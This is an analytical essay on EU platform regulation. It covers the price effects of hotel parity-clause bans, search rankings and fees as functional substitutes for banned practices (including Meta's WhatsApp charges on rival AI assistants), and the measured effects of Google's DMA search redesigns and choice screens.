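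The other draft, *The Price Effects of Banning Price Parity Clauses in the EU* (Ma, Mantovani and colleagues, 2022), erred in the opposite direction because it covered only websites and booking sites. It found price changes of between −0.4% and −1.0% in France, none of them distinguishable from zero, and similar results for Germany and Austria. It concluded that the bans had not reduced prices by much. The later version added phone, email and desk bookings, which made up nearly half of all sales, and found a price cut.

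Ten European competition authorities monitored hotel prices in 2016 using data from price-comparison websites. Ennis and colleagues cite the authorities' report as evidence that hotels increasingly charged different prices on different booking sites, while Ma and colleagues cite it as evidence that hotels did so only to a small extent.

### Did the full bans backfire?

Any case that the bans backfired would rest on the right-hand columns of the first table. Full bans brought no consistent rise in occupancy, and revenue per room fell in Paris, Milan and Rome and probably in Vienna. Klopack and Pierri suggest that showrooming may be the reason, because booking sites that lose guests to hotels' own websites may spend less on advertising and search tools. They say the occupancy results suggest something like this but decline to draw strong conclusions.

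Revenue per room is a poor measure of whether a ban backfired, because it also falls when the ban lowers prices as intended. Revenue per room is the price multiplied by the share of rooms sold, so its percentage change is roughly the sum of the percentage changes in each. In Vienna, the price fell by 4.0% and occupancy was flat, so almost all of the lost revenue came from guests paying less. In Italy, lower prices account for about three quarters of the fall in revenue implied by the price and occupancy estimates.

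Hotels may also have kept more of what they earned. In a trade survey that Klopack and Pierri use, booking sites' share of bookings grew from 18.1% in 2013 to 26.1% in 2019 in three countries with full bans, and from 15.8% to 29.7% in countries that kept narrow clauses. If the bans caused the entire 5.9-point difference in growth, and hotels pay 15% commission, the bans saved hotels about 0.9% of revenue. This is an upper estimate because the share was already growing slightly faster in the countries that kept narrow clauses before the bans.

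Paris is the only place where the loss comes mainly from empty rooms, and the attacks of 13 November 2015, three months after the French ban, are an obvious alternative explanation. Ma and colleagues report that room nights at the Paris hotels in their sample fell by 36% between November and December, compared with 7% in the rest of France. Klopack and Pierri's paper does not discuss the attacks. Their estimate of the effect on occupancy in Paris also ranges from −2.0 points with the synthetic control to −8.0 with an ordinary difference-in-differences. We would expect such a gap if a shock unrelated to booking contracts had hit a single city.

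The Paris result matters more because the other revenue losses are less certain. In a robustness check, Klopack and Pierri report nearly identical estimates with wider margins of error. Only the fall in Paris remains statistically significant, and the falls in Italy and Austria could be zero.

Without Paris, the remaining finding is that occupancy did not rise in Austria or Italy. If a 1% cut in hotel prices across a city brings 0.3% more bookings, a 4% cut in Vienna would bring 1.2% more, raising occupancy from 74% by about 0.9 percentage points. Klopack and Pierri estimate a rise of 0.1 points in Vienna, with a margin of error of 1.2 points, so a gain of 0.9 is compatible with their result. The study could easily have missed an ordinary response to lower prices.

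There are other reasons to doubt the under-investment explanation. None of these studies measured what booking sites spent. A site builds its search tools once and uses them in every country, so if a ban in Austria had made them worse, travellers to the comparison cities would have suffered too, and the comparison would have shown no difference. Only a cut in spending aimed at one country, such as local search advertising, could produce the pattern. Booking.com also visibly kept improving its service. Ma and colleagues note that it launched a chat tool for guests and hotels in May 2016 and a tool for booking activities two months later. These launches don't rule out a smaller cut in spending elsewhere.

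A simpler explanation is that many of the discounts went to people who would have stayed anyway. A guest who has already chosen a hotel calls the desk and gets a lower rate, so the hotel earns less from that guest and sells no extra room. This fits the data from the French chains, where total nights were flat while bookings moved from the booking sites to the phone. The attacks in Paris cannot explain this result because the chains' data exclude the city. If so, the ban moved money from hotels and booking sites to guests, with little effect on how many people travelled.

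The evidence does not support the claim that full bans backfired. The table classifies each result using the terms defined at the start, with lower room prices, lower commissions and freer pricing across channels as the goals.

| Rule change | Outcome | Study | Finding | Kind of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide to narrow | Room price, all bookings | Klopack and Pierri | Down about 1.5% | Intended |
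| Wide to narrow | Occupancy | Klopack and Pierri | Up about 1 point, but not with other weights | Side effect, tentative |
| Wide to narrow | How often the hotel's website is cheaper, mid-level and luxury | Ennis and colleagues | More often | Intended |
| Wide to narrow | The same, budget hotels | Ennis and colleagues | Less often | Opposite |
| Narrow to full ban | Room price, all bookings | Klopack and Pierri | Down 3% to 4% in Austria and Italy; no clear change in Paris or Brussels | Intended in two, null in two |
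| Narrow to full ban | Posted prices on Booking.com | Mantovani and colleagues | Down 2.6%, then 1.6% | Intended, shrinking |
| Narrow to full ban | Chain hotels' online prices | Ma and colleagues | No clear change | Null |
| Narrow to full ban | Chain hotels' phone and desk prices | Ma and colleagues | Down 5.3% | Intended |
| Narrow to full ban | Commission, one hotel group | Ma and colleagues | About 1% lower than elsewhere | Close to null |
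| Narrow to full ban | Channel shares | Ma and colleagues | From booking sites to phone and desk | Side effect |
| Narrow to full ban | Revenue per room | Klopack and Pierri | Lower in most cities, mainly through lower prices outside Paris | Side effect |

Only budget hotels showed the opposite effect. This is not evidence against full bans in particular, because the effect was larger in the countries that adopted only the narrower rule than in France and Germany. The effect was also on relative prices, so it does not show that guests of budget hotels paid more. Ennis and colleagues suggest that thin margins leave these hotels little room to vary their prices, but that would explain the absence of an effect better than an opposite one.

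### Since Booking.com dropped its clauses in 2024

None of these studies measures what happened when the Digital Markets Act forced Booking.com to drop its parity clauses across the European Economic Area. Their data on hotel prices and occupancy end in December 2018 at the latest. Ma and colleagues discuss the 2024 ban only as a future event. They expect it to have a larger effect than the French law did, because the act also restricts some of the practices that booking sites can use in place of the clauses.

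The earlier national bans offer a way to measure the effect of the new law's ban on parity clauses. Spain, the Netherlands and the Czech Republic had no national ban in the years that Klopack and Pierri studied, while France, Austria, Italy and Belgium had already outlawed the clauses. If Booking.com kept its narrow clauses in the first group until 2024, the new law removed them there and changed little about contracts in the second. Researchers could compare the two groups before and after the deadline. The act's other duties began at the same time in both groups, so they would cancel out if they had the same effect in each. The data would have to include phone and desk bookings, or the study could miss a real effect, as the 2022 draft did.

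## Banned practices that return in another form

Ma and colleagues suspected that French hotels kept their online prices uniform after the 2015 ban because they feared booking sites would rank them lower in search results. If so, the sites could use their rankings to achieve part of what they had previously achieved by contract. A permitted practice that has the same effect as a prohibited one is called a *functional equivalent*.

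### When a firm finds a substitute

A rule names a practice, such as a contract clause, and the firm stops using it. The firm's reason for the practice remains, because the result is still worth money. The firm then looks among the things the law still allows for another way to get that result. Let V be what the result is worth to the firm and s the cost of the permitted substitute. The firm will switch to the substitute if

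s < V

and otherwise give up the result, which is what the lawmaker wanted.

Suppose a booking site earns an extra €10 million a year when hotels do not undercut it. A parity clause prevents undercutting at almost no cost to the site. After a ban, the site could instead demote hotels that charge less elsewhere, but it would lose €3 million in bookings because guests would see less suitable hotels first. It would still be €7 million better off than if it let hotels undercut it, so it demotes them. The ban then has no effect on hotel prices, and guests get worse search results. If the lawmaker's goal was to make guests better off overall, the ban has backfired. If demoting hotels cost €12 million, the site would let them undercut it and the ban would work.

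Many substitutes achieve only part of what the banned practice did. If demotion protects €6 million of the €10 million, the site still uses it, but some hotels cut their prices and the ban partly succeeds.

### Search rankings in place of parity clauses

*Hotel Rankings of Online Travel Agents, Channel Pricing, and Consumer Protection* (Hunold, Kesler and Laitenberger, 2018) tested whether booking sites demote hotels that are cheaper elsewhere. A journal version, *Rankings of Online Travel Agents, Channel Pricing, and Consumer Protection*, appeared in 2020.

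From July 2016 to January 2017 they searched Booking.com and Expedia for one-night stays for two people in 250 destinations across 13 countries, mostly in Europe. They collected more than two million listings from each site, and took prices on the hotels' own websites from Kayak, a price-comparison site. Their main estimates compare each hotel with itself at different times, so a permanently better location cannot explain the result. They also controlled for the hotel's price on the booking site, its guest rating, its recent bookings there and whether it had paid for a better position.

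A hotel whose price on the booking site was 10% higher than its price elsewhere ranked lower by about this many places:

| Where the hotel was cheaper | Places lost on Booking.com | Places lost on Expedia |
|---|---|---|
| Its own website | 1.0 | 3.4 |
| The other of the two booking sites | 0.8 | 3.9 |

These are small losses in lists where the average listing stood at position 108 on Booking.com and 134 on Expedia. Hotels that joined Booking.com's Preferred Partner Programme, which charges a higher commission, gained about 75 places. But a few places matter more at the top of a list than in the middle. In a second analysis, which concentrates on the first ten positions, a 10% price gap with a hotel's own website hurt the hotel's position on Booking.com as much as losing 0.3 points from a guest rating out of ten. The link was clearest for gaps of 10% or more, and often weak for smaller ones.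 Position affects bookings because most people don't re-sort the list. In a study by Raluca Ursu that Hunold and colleagues cite, only 34% of users of one booking site sorted or filtered their results.

If platforms were using rankings to replace the banned clauses, hotels that charge less on their own websites should fall further in the rankings where the clauses were illegal. On Expedia, these hotels fell significantly further in France and Germany than in countries that still allowed narrow clauses. Booking.com treated them much the same in both groups of countries. The comparison is only suggestive, because the data begin after the French and German bans and the countries differ in other ways.

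There is also an innocent explanation. A booking site earns money only when someone books through it, so it has reason to favour hotels with a high expected commission:

expected commission per viewer = commission rate × price × share of viewers who book on the site

Suppose two hotels each charge €100 a room on a booking site and pay it a 15% commission. Ten in every hundred viewers book the first hotel on the site. The second hotel offers the same room for €90 on its own website, so some viewers book directly and only eight in every hundred book on the site. For every hundred viewers, the site earns €150 from the first hotel and €120 from the second. It will therefore rank the first hotel higher without checking prices on other websites.

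Hunold and colleagues tried to rule this out by controlling for each hotel's recent bookings on the site, which should track how often viewers book. The link with prices elsewhere remained, but they accept that recent bookings may not capture the whole effect. Expedia told hotels that their visibility depended partly on how competitive their rates on its site were, whereas Booking.com promised competition authorities in 2015 that its algorithm would not "take into account directly" whether a hotel complied with price parity. That wording would still allow lower prices elsewhere to affect a hotel's ranking indirectly, by reducing its bookings on the site.

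A hotel that undercuts a booking site loses visibility whether or not the site deliberately penalizes it, though a deliberate penalty can be much harsher. In one model, a site announces that it will demote whichever of two hotels offers the bigger discount on its own website. Each hotel can then gain by discounting slightly less than the other, until neither offers a discount, which is the same outcome as under a parity clause.

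Actual hotels did not closely match that outcome. Where the researchers could compare the two prices, the hotel's own website was cheaper than Booking.com in about 27% of cases, by 12% on average. Rankings therefore look like a partial substitute for the clauses. This may help explain why online prices changed so little after the French ban. But booking sites probably cared about expected commission before any ban, so the evidence does not show that they adopted the practice in response.

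### Amazon's checks on sellers' prices

Amazon also had a parity clause, which forbade independent sellers on its European marketplace from charging less elsewhere. It dropped the clause in 2013 after the German and British competition authorities opened investigations.

Amazon still monitors prices. If an offer is much more expensive than recent prices on or off Amazon, its pricing policy allows it to remove the offer or withhold the "buy box", the purchase button that Amazon gives to one seller when several offer the same product. A seller might charge €50 on Amazon, to cover its fees, and €44 on its own website. If Amazon withholds the button, the seller can win it back by lowering its Amazon price or raising its website price. Raising the website price would produce the result that the old clause required.

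In June 2025 the Bundeskartellamt gave its preliminary view that Amazon's price controls were abusive, partly because Amazon also sells goods itself and so influenced its competitors' prices. In February 2026 the Bundeskartellamt prohibited the controls except in exceptional cases such as excessive pricing, and Amazon said it would appeal. Amazon argues that it should not have to promote uncompetitive offers.

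That argument has some merit, because a limit on high prices can benefit the shopper on Amazon while a parity clause cannot. Whether the controls work like the old clause depends on how often sellers respond by raising prices elsewhere. The German case does not depend on that, because it concerns Amazon's power over prices on its own marketplace.

### Meta's choice between consent and payment

Meta makes its money from advertising that draws on users' combined data, so it would lose revenue whenever a user refused the consent that the DMA requires. It therefore required Facebook and Instagram users in the EU to agree to the use of their data, pay a subscription for a version without adverts, or leave.

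Meta did ask for consent, and its fee had some legal support. In July 2023, the Court of Justice accepted in a data protection case that a company may offer an equivalent service to people who refuse consent, for an appropriate fee if necessary. The Commission objected that under the DMA users must also be able to choose a less personalised but equivalent service, and that Meta offered only full consent or a subscription.

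The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), which accompanies its review of the DMA, reports that on 24 April 2025 the Commission found that Meta's model broke the law. Meta appealed and also proposed a version of both services that uses less personal data and shows less personalised adverts. Since the end of January 2026, users have been able to choose between sharing all their data and sharing less, and the paid version without adverts is still available. The new choice came almost two years after the duty began to apply to Meta in March 2024.

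The Commission's figures for gatekeepers suggest why it matters that users can refuse for free. At some companies more than 45% of users withhold consent, and in some situations up to 90% do. The document does not give a separate rate for Meta. In April 2026 the Commission was still planning to collect evidence on how many people chose the less personalised adverts. The law has changed the options that Meta's users see, but its effect on how much data Meta combines is not yet known.

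### Rival AI assistants on WhatsApp

Meta also owns WhatsApp, where a dispute over AI assistants went through the whole sequence in eight months. Businesses connect their systems to WhatsApp through an interface called the WhatsApp Business API. An airline, for example, might use it to answer passengers' questions. Developers of AI assistants also used it to let people chat with ChatGPT, Perplexity or smaller assistants such as Luzia inside WhatsApp. Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, is built into the app.

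On 15 October 2025 Meta announced new terms that would bar general-purpose AI assistants from the interface starting 15 January 2026. The Commission opened formal proceedings on 4 December. On 9 February 2026 it sent Meta a statement of objections, which sets out its charges, and warned that it might order Meta to restore access during the investigation.

Italy had moved faster. Its competition authority made Meta suspend the ban, and Meta responded by charging developers €0.0572 for each AI reply in Italy from 16 February, according to Digital Watch's *Italy becomes test case for WhatsApp AI chatbot monetisation* (2026). On 4 March Meta extended this approach to the rest of the European Economic Area (EEA). Dataconomy reported that rival assistants could return for 12 months, at €0.0490 to €0.1323 per message depending on the country.

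These small sums add up, because Meta charged for every message an assistant sent. Meta's *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026) gives the example of a single question that an assistant answers in three messages, which counts as three charges. For a person who receives ten messages a day, the developer would have paid between €14.70 and €39.69 in a 30-day month, on top of the cost of running the model. If a rival earns r from a message and spends c on producing it, it can afford to stay on WhatsApp only when

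r − c ≥ f

where f is Meta's fee. When f is larger than any rival's margin, the fee keeps out the same firms as a ban. An assistant that people use for free has a very small r. Meta AI paid nothing, because it does not use the interface.

The Commission reached the same conclusion in April. In a second set of charges against Meta, it described the new policy as "in effect equivalent" to the ban, according to 1848's *Commission sends Meta fresh charge sheet on possible interim measures* (2026). It also extended its investigation to Italy.

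Meta then made two concessions. It suspended the fee in Europe for a month from 13 May, which the Commission said was equivalent to what it would have imposed itself (Crofts, 2026, *WhatsApp suspends AI chatbot fee*). Meta also proposed a longer-term arrangement that would have given rivals free access up to a message limit and charged them beyond it, so they would have had to pay once they became popular. The Interaction Company of California, which makes the assistant Poke, said the proposal resolved none of the competition concerns, and the founder of the French start-up Agentik called it discriminatory because it would not apply to Meta's own assistant (Aaj News, 2026, *Meta offers AI rival chatbots limited free WhatsApp access*).

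On 9 June 2026 the European Commission ordered Meta to give rival assistants free access to WhatsApp within five working days, on the terms that applied before 15 October 2025. The Commission called Meta's access fee "in practice equivalent to the previous access ban" in *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026). The order lasts until the investigation ends, or until June 2029 at the latest, according to competition commissioner Teresa Ribera's *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026). The finding is provisional, since an interim order requires only an apparent infringement and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm.

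Meta said that OpenAI and other very large companies would now get a paid product for nothing. It called the order "regulatory overreach subsidized by the many European companies that pay", as ABC News' *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (2026) reported. This argument was weak in June. Businesses paid to send marketing and certain other messages, but since November 2024 they had not paid for ordinary replies to customers, the category that includes an assistant's answers. The argument became stronger on 1 October 2026, when Meta began charging businesses for these replies, as Meta (2026) had announced, while AI assistants in the EEA continued to send them free. This difference is a side effect of the order and will last as long as the old terms do.

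Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August 2026, according to Slaughter and May (2026), the law firm acting for Meta. In the full decision, published on 20 October, the Commission rejects Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressure justified excluding them and that the fees had restored meaningful access, according to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. There is a precedent in Meta's favour. The Commission imposed interim measures on the data company IMS Health in 2001, but the court suspended them within a few months and the Commission eventually withdrew them, according to the law firm Steptoe (2026).

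The Commission acted under ordinary competition law, which prohibits a company from abusing a dominant position, rather than under the DMA. Meta is a gatekeeper, and the Commission can impose interim measures under the DMA, but only for an apparent breach of one of the duties the law lists. Steptoe explains that none of them fitted. The closest requires gatekeepers to open their messaging services to rival messaging apps, not to AI assistants. A ban on abuse could cover both the exclusion and the fee without anyone having to foresee either.

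Meta's original policy still applies where regulators have not intervened. Since 15 January 2026, its terms have allowed general-purpose assistants on the interface only where the law requires it. Meta still charges them in Brazil but not in Turkey, which it added on 15 October to the list of places where it allows them.

### The price of banning a result

Lawmakers can make it harder for companies to replace a banned practice with a similar one by banning the effect as well as the practice. *Europe killed the parity clause. Parity didn't die*, an opinion article in the trade publication Hospitality Net, notes that the DMA's ban on parity clauses for hotel prices also covers measures of equivalent effect. The article argues that rankings now have the same effect as the clauses and may therefore break the law, but adds that no European regulator has tested this yet.

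Such a test would be difficult to apply. A regulator can read a contract to see whether it contains a parity clause. To show that a ranking has an equivalent effect, it would have to determine whether a site demotes hotels for being cheaper elsewhere or only because fewer people book them. Hunold and colleagues could not fully separate the two, even with data on millions of listings. A regulator could demand to see the algorithm, but might find only code that estimates expected commission.

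The regulator would also have to decide what to prohibit. If it banned every ranking in which a hotel places lower because its own website is cheaper, booking sites could no longer rank hotels by how often people book them. Ranking this way helps the sites' profits, but the booking rate is also a useful clue to what guests want. If the regulator banned only deliberate penalties, as Booking.com's 2015 promise did, hotels with cheaper websites could still rank lower because fewer people book them through the booking site.

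The WhatsApp fee raises a similar problem. Some fee between zero and €0.13 might let rivals compete, but Meta cannot know in advance which one the Commission would accept. The interim order avoids the question by restoring the earlier terms. Ribera presented this as an advantage, since Meta only had to do what it had done before. Regulators can restore earlier terms only when a firm has withdrawn something it used to offer, so this would not help with hotel rankings. Doing so may also discourage cautious platforms from opening interfaces at all. According to Steptoe, the Commission can establish an abuse more easily when a dominant firm closes an interface it had opened than when it refuses access from the start.

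Uncertainty also makes a rule against results effective. In the earlier example, demoting hotels cost the booking site €3 million and protected €10 million. If the site thinks there is a 40% chance that a regulator will treat the demotion as a parity clause and fine it €20 million, the expected fine adds €8 million to the cost. The total of €11 million exceeds the €10 million protected, so the site stops. But another site might rank hotels only by how often guests book them, earn an extra €5 million because guests like the results, and face the same 40% risk because a regulator cannot easily tell the two rankings apart. The expected fine would exceed the site's gain, so it would abandon its ranking too, and its guests would have a worse search tool.

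## Google's redesigned search pages and choice screens: who gained and who lost

The DMA's ban on self-preferencing prohibits an outcome rather than a specific practice, and it lets the gatekeeper decide how to lay out the search page. To comply, Google made more than 20 changes to its results page in the European Economic Area, most of them in early 2024. The measured effects of those changes depend heavily on what Google put in the space it cleared.

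### Where the attention goes

Users look at only the first few items on a results page, so when Google removes one of its own units, something else moves into view. That may be a direct rival of Google's service, an intermediary such as Booking.com, a supplier such as a hotel or an airline, or another part of Google, such as an advert. Google has acknowledged that more room for comparison sites means less for suppliers, according to *Who benefits from Google's SERP?* (Calzada, Duch-Brown and colleagues, 2026), where SERP means "search engine results page".

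Suppliers can lose from the removal even though they never competed with Google, because Google's unit also sent them customers. Suppose the unit attracted U users and a share d of them went on to suppliers' own websites. Once the unit is gone, a share s of the same users reach those websites some other way. Visits to suppliers change by

U × (s − d)

Suppliers gain from a redesign only if the new page leads the old unit's users to them more often than the unit did. For example, if a hotel unit attracted 300 users in every 1,000 searches and sent 40% of them to hotels' websites, hotels got 120 visits. If only 25% of those 300 users reach a hotel's website from the new page, hotels get 75 visits, 45 fewer than before.

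The table gives the main changes of early 2024. The hotel entries draw partly on PhocusWire, a travel trade publication.

| Search | What Google removed | What it added or kept |
|---|---|---|
| Places | The clickable map and the link to Google Maps, on desktop computers | A "directions" button, and new lists of local businesses that link to Google Maps |
| Flights | The Google Flights unit | "Airlines options", with links to airlines, and "Flight sites", with links to comparison sites and sometimes Google Flights |
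| Hotels | The map link, the price calendar and a box of three hotels with prices and ratings | More room for comparison and booking sites |
| Products | Some links to Google Shopping | "Product Websites", with links to comparison sites, and "Product View", a second unit |

### Maps: users took a longer route to the same service

Google did not replace its map link with a link to a rival. Besides the extra searches for Google Maps by name, *Is Competition Only One Click Away?* found a similar rise in searches for plain "maps". Organic visits to Google Maps, which come from unpaid search results, rose by about 40%. (The paper also gives this as "more than 33%". These are probably the same estimate, since a coefficient of 0.33 on its logarithmic scale corresponds to about 39%.) Total visits to Google Maps did not change measurably.

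Before the change, only 21% of EU desktop visits to Google Maps came from organic search, so a 40% rise there adds about 8% to the total. The study's estimates of the total increase range from 8% to 12%, but their margins of error are wide enough to include zero. A large loss is still unlikely based on these estimates. In the researchers' preferred comparison, with European countries outside the EU, there is a 96% chance that visits did not fall by more than 5%.

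Average monthly visits to the Google Maps website rose by 52% in the EU between 2023 and 2024, but they rose by 54% in the comparison countries. Comparing only EU visits before and after the change would have given a very different answer, suggesting that Google gained greatly from the law.

Bing Maps did not gain visits, and its desktop traffic may have fallen. Searches for Mappy, a French service that people in France had looked up more often than Google Maps, declined slightly. Searches for Apple Maps rose by about 28%, but the increase equals less than 0.2% of searches for Google Maps and is no longer statistically significant when the researchers drop weeks with too few searches to measure.

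Rivals had little chance of gaining users from the extra searches. In France, Germany, Italy and Spain, Google Maps appeared among the first two results for the word "maps", so even a user with no preference was likely to end up there. Apple had no web version of its maps until releasing a test version in July 2024. That December, Google Maps had 702 million visits worldwide, Bing Maps 13.2 million and Apple's test site 231,000.

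Users may have been slightly worse off. Visits to Google Maps became about 5% shorter, and the share of visits that ended within ten seconds rose by 16%. Some of these users had probably clicked the "directions" button, which opens a route from their current location even if they only wanted to see where a shop is. The researchers think a worse experience could explain the changes, but they also suggest that the mix of users may have changed, or that people who had already spent time on an extra search were in more of a hurry.

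The study covers only desktop computers, which is its main limit. On phones the map stayed clickable throughout 2024, and it usually opened an app the user already had. The study's traffic and search volumes are also commercial estimates, not counts from Google.

### Flights: smaller firms gained visits

For flights, Google did put other firms in the space. The redesign took effect on 6 March 2024. Calzada and colleagues compared visits to airline and comparison websites in France, Germany, Italy and Spain with visits in Britain and the United States, where the page stayed the same. They used data from the analytics company Similarweb for November 2023 to December 2024. The table shows the estimated change in organic visits.

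| Websites | Desktop | Phones |
|---|---|---|
| All airlines | +6.5% | No clear change |
| Low-cost airlines | +14.3% | No clear change (estimate +8.1%) |
| Low-cost airlines with less-visited websites | +27.4% | +21.9% |
| Traditional network airlines | +3.9% | No clear change |
| All comparison and booking sites | +21.3% | +18.8% |
| Three largest in each country | No clear change | No clear change |
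| Sites outside the top five | +23.5% | +20.1% |
| Aggregators, which send users elsewhere to book | +28.9% | +18.2% |
| Online travel agencies, which take the booking | +15.4% | +19.0% |

The study's summary says that low-cost airlines gained 14% to 28% on desktop. The lower figure is for the whole group, and the upper one is for those with less-visited websites, where the margin of error is about 24 points either way. The summary also says that smaller comparison sites gained up to 28.9%. That is the estimate for aggregators of every size, and sites outside the top five gained 23.5%. (All these figures are coefficients on a logarithmic scale, so the larger ones slightly understate the percentage change. A coefficient of 0.289 means a rise of about 33%.)

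The averages support neither the traffic loss reported by Skyscanner, one of the largest comparison sites, nor Google's argument that large intermediaries may have gained at the airlines' expense. But results differed by country. The three largest sites lost about 7% of their organic desktop visits in Germany and gained about 5% in the other three countries.

Airlines' total website visits from all sources rose by an estimated 0.6%, with a margin of error of nearly four percentage points. Organic search brings in less than a third of visits in the sample, so a 6.5% increase in organic visits would raise the total by only about 2%, which the study could easily miss. The redesign clearly gave airlines more free clicks from Google, but it is less clear whether it gave them more customers.

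Total desktop visits to comparison sites rose by 14.9%, but the redesign may not explain all of that increase. Visits by people who typed the address or used a bookmark, which a new results page does not directly affect, rose by 10% on desktop and by 21% on phones, where they grew more than organic visits. Calzada and colleagues suggest that some of these people had first discovered the site through Google and then came back, but comparison sites may instead have been growing faster in the four EU countries for other reasons. On phones, the gap between the two groups of countries was already shifting before March 2024, and the researchers describe those results as suggestive. The airline estimates look sounder because the two groups moved together before the redesign and direct visits barely changed after it.

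The study also examined whether travellers paid less. It compared fares from the EU to Britain, for which bookings mostly start from the new page, with fares from Britain to the EU. Fares posted a week before departure fell by about 3%. Fares posted a month before did not change, and neither did an average weighted by when people book. About 86% of the observations are for routes between Britain and Spain, so the results are weak evidence about the rest of Europe.

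One of the study's four authors works at the research centre of the Commission, which enforces the law. The finding deserves a check by researchers with no such tie, but it fits earlier evidence. Chiou (2017) found that rival travel sites lost clicks when Google built its flight service into search results. The rule was intended to increase visits to less prominent rivals, as happened after Google removed the service.

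### Hotels: one channel shrank

The most quoted hotel figures come from Mirai, which helps hotels sell rooms directly and runs their campaigns on Google Hotel Ads. Hotels and booking sites bid there to show their prices side by side. In Mirai's comparison of 3,450 hotels between 1 January and 22 April 2024, published by PhocusWire, clicks through Google Hotel Ads were 30% lower in the markets under the DMA than in other markets, and direct bookings were as much as 36% lower.

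These numbers cover one channel, and hotels that lose bookings there can still get them through others. Delgado's *Who are the winners and losers of Google's implementation of the DMA?*, an article on Mirai's own site, compares the 120 days before and after 19 January 2024, when the hotel changes began. Google Hotels' share of hotels' direct bookings fell by 17% in the EU and rose by 14% elsewhere, a gap of about 31 points, which is close to the headline figure. The share from trivago, another service that compares hotel prices, rose by 36% in the EU, and Tripadvisor's rose by 6%.

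By Delgado's figures, about 110 of every 1,000 direct bookings at an EU hotel came through Google Hotels before the change, and about 90 after it. Trivago and Tripadvisor replaced about 5 of the lost 20. If Google Hotels would otherwise have grown as it did outside the EU, the shortfall is nearer 35. So even if all those guests had gone to a booking site, the hotel would have lost 3% or 4% of its direct bookings, about a tenth of the loss a casual reader might infer from "36% fewer direct bookings".

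Nobody outside Google knows where the missing bookings went. PhocusWire's article describes it as plausible that Booking.com and Expedia got them. Delgado expects that hotels lost no bookings overall, because demand for rooms did not change, and guesses that between 0.5% and 1% moved to booking sites. It is unclear whether this is a share of direct bookings or of all bookings. If it is a share of all bookings, a hotel with €1 million in room revenue would pay 15% commission on €5,000 to €10,000 of it. That would be a small cost of €750 to €1,500, less whatever the hotel would have paid Google for the clicks.

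In December 2024, Google published results from an experiment in which it removed hotel features from European search results altogether (Bethell, 2024, *Sharing data on our DMA hotels test*). Traffic to hotels fell by more than 10%, while traffic to intermediaries stayed largely flat. Users ran more searches, took longer to find hotels and gave up more often. Google then stopped the test.

Google's test measured a different change from the one Mirai studied, though it is sometimes taken as confirmation of Mirai's figures. Mirai compared the page before and after early 2024, whereas Google started from the page it had already redesigned and removed what was left of its hotel unit. In Mirai's account, hotels lost customers to intermediaries, but in Google's test the intermediaries gained nothing and some of the traffic disappeared. In the terms used above, s was below d for hotels, because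 Google's unit had been sending them visitors who did not find another way there.

Google was under investigation when it published these results, and they served as an argument against a stricter design. Bethell, Google's legal director, gives no sample size, duration, list of countries or margin of error. Google's *The Digital Markets Act* later claimed that free direct booking traffic had fallen by up to 30% in "key parts" of European tourism, but it also omits these details and gives only the worst case, not an average. Still, only Google can show different pages to randomly chosen users, so a properly documented version of its test would be better evidence than anything Mirai or an outside researcher could produce.

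Without Google's help, an independent test would need each hotel's bookings from every channel, including booking sites and the telephone, and the commission paid on each. It would also need hotels that do not buy Google Hotel Ads, since Mirai's customers are probably the ones most exposed to changes in those ads. The test could compare guests of the same hotel, because the new page appears only to searchers in certain places. A hotel in Barcelona receives French guests, who saw the redesigned page, and British guests, who did not. If French guests moved from the hotel's website to Booking.com after January 2024 and British guests did not, the redesign is the likely reason. The data would need to end before November 2024, because Booking.com had to drop its parity clauses by then.

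### Shopping: one new unit offset another

Püplichhuisen and Sirries (2025) studied what Google showed for about 27,000 product searches on several dates between 2022 and 2024. According to Calzada and colleagues' summary of the results, the new "Product Websites" unit nearly tripled the presence of comparison-shopping services on the results page. But Google launched "Product View" at the same time, which appeared more often and more prominently, and probably drew more attention. Püplichhuisen and Sirries leave open whether comparison services ended up with better conditions to compete.

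The study counts appearances on the page, not clicks, so it can't show who gained customers. It does show that counting rivals' links is a poor test of compliance. If a comparison service goes from one link to three but a new unit pushes all three further down, the service may well lose visitors.

A trade association also told the Commission that certain retailers had lost 40% to 50% of their organic traffic because of the changes. The association has an interest in the outcome, and the figure describes only its worst-hit members. The cause is also uncertain, because Google launched AI Overviews, which place AI-written answers in the search results, in the EU in late March 2025. Trade associations complain that these also reduce clicks to other websites, so any loss measured across 2025 may combine the effects of both changes.

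Waldfogel (2024) found that Amazon's store ranked Amazon's own products above comparable ones from other sellers, and that this advantage shrank after the Commission named Amazon a gatekeeper in September 2023. The DMA was meant to have this effect on rankings, but the finding does not show whether other sellers sold more.

### Choice screens

A choice screen asks users to pick a service from a list, usually when they set up a device or install a browser. The maps researchers think one might have done more for rival mapping services than removing a link. Its effect on market share depends on how many people see it and what they then do:

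change in rivals' share = share of devices that show the screen × share of users who pick a rival they would not otherwise have used × share who keep it

If 30% of devices show the choice screen in a year, 10% of those users switch to a new rival, and 80% of those who switch stay with it, rivals gain 2.4 percentage points.

The best evidence comes from search engines on Android phones, where antitrust authorities acted before the DMA applied. *Competition and defaults in online search* (Decarolis, Li and Paternollo, 2025) examines measures in the European Economic Area, Russia and Turkey that weakened Google's position as the pre-installed search engine. Google's market share fell, as intended, but the size of the fall varied between countries because the remedies and local markets differed. Russia, for example, already had a large domestic search engine, Yandex, that users knew. Familiarity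 probably matters a lot, since a field experiment by Allcott and colleagues found that Google's hold on search comes mainly from inattention and beliefs about its quality, not from the effort of switching.

For browsers, the evidence since 2024 is weaker. In an April 2026 staff document, the European Commission states that the DMA's choice screens and related measures are already benefiting smaller companies, citing the browser makers' own figures. Aloha reported a 250% increase in new users, Opera reported 164% growth in new EU users on iPhones, and Mozilla reported that Firefox's daily users on iPhones and iPads had doubled in Germany and France.

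Opera published its figure on 18 March 2024, eleven days after the duty took effect, so it describes the first rush. It also counts new users, not total users. If a browser with a million users normally adds 20,000 a month, a 164% increase raises that to 52,800, and the extra arrivals equal about 3% of its existing users. The Firefox figure is more informative because it counts daily users and appeared a year after the rule began. None of the three figures has a comparison group.

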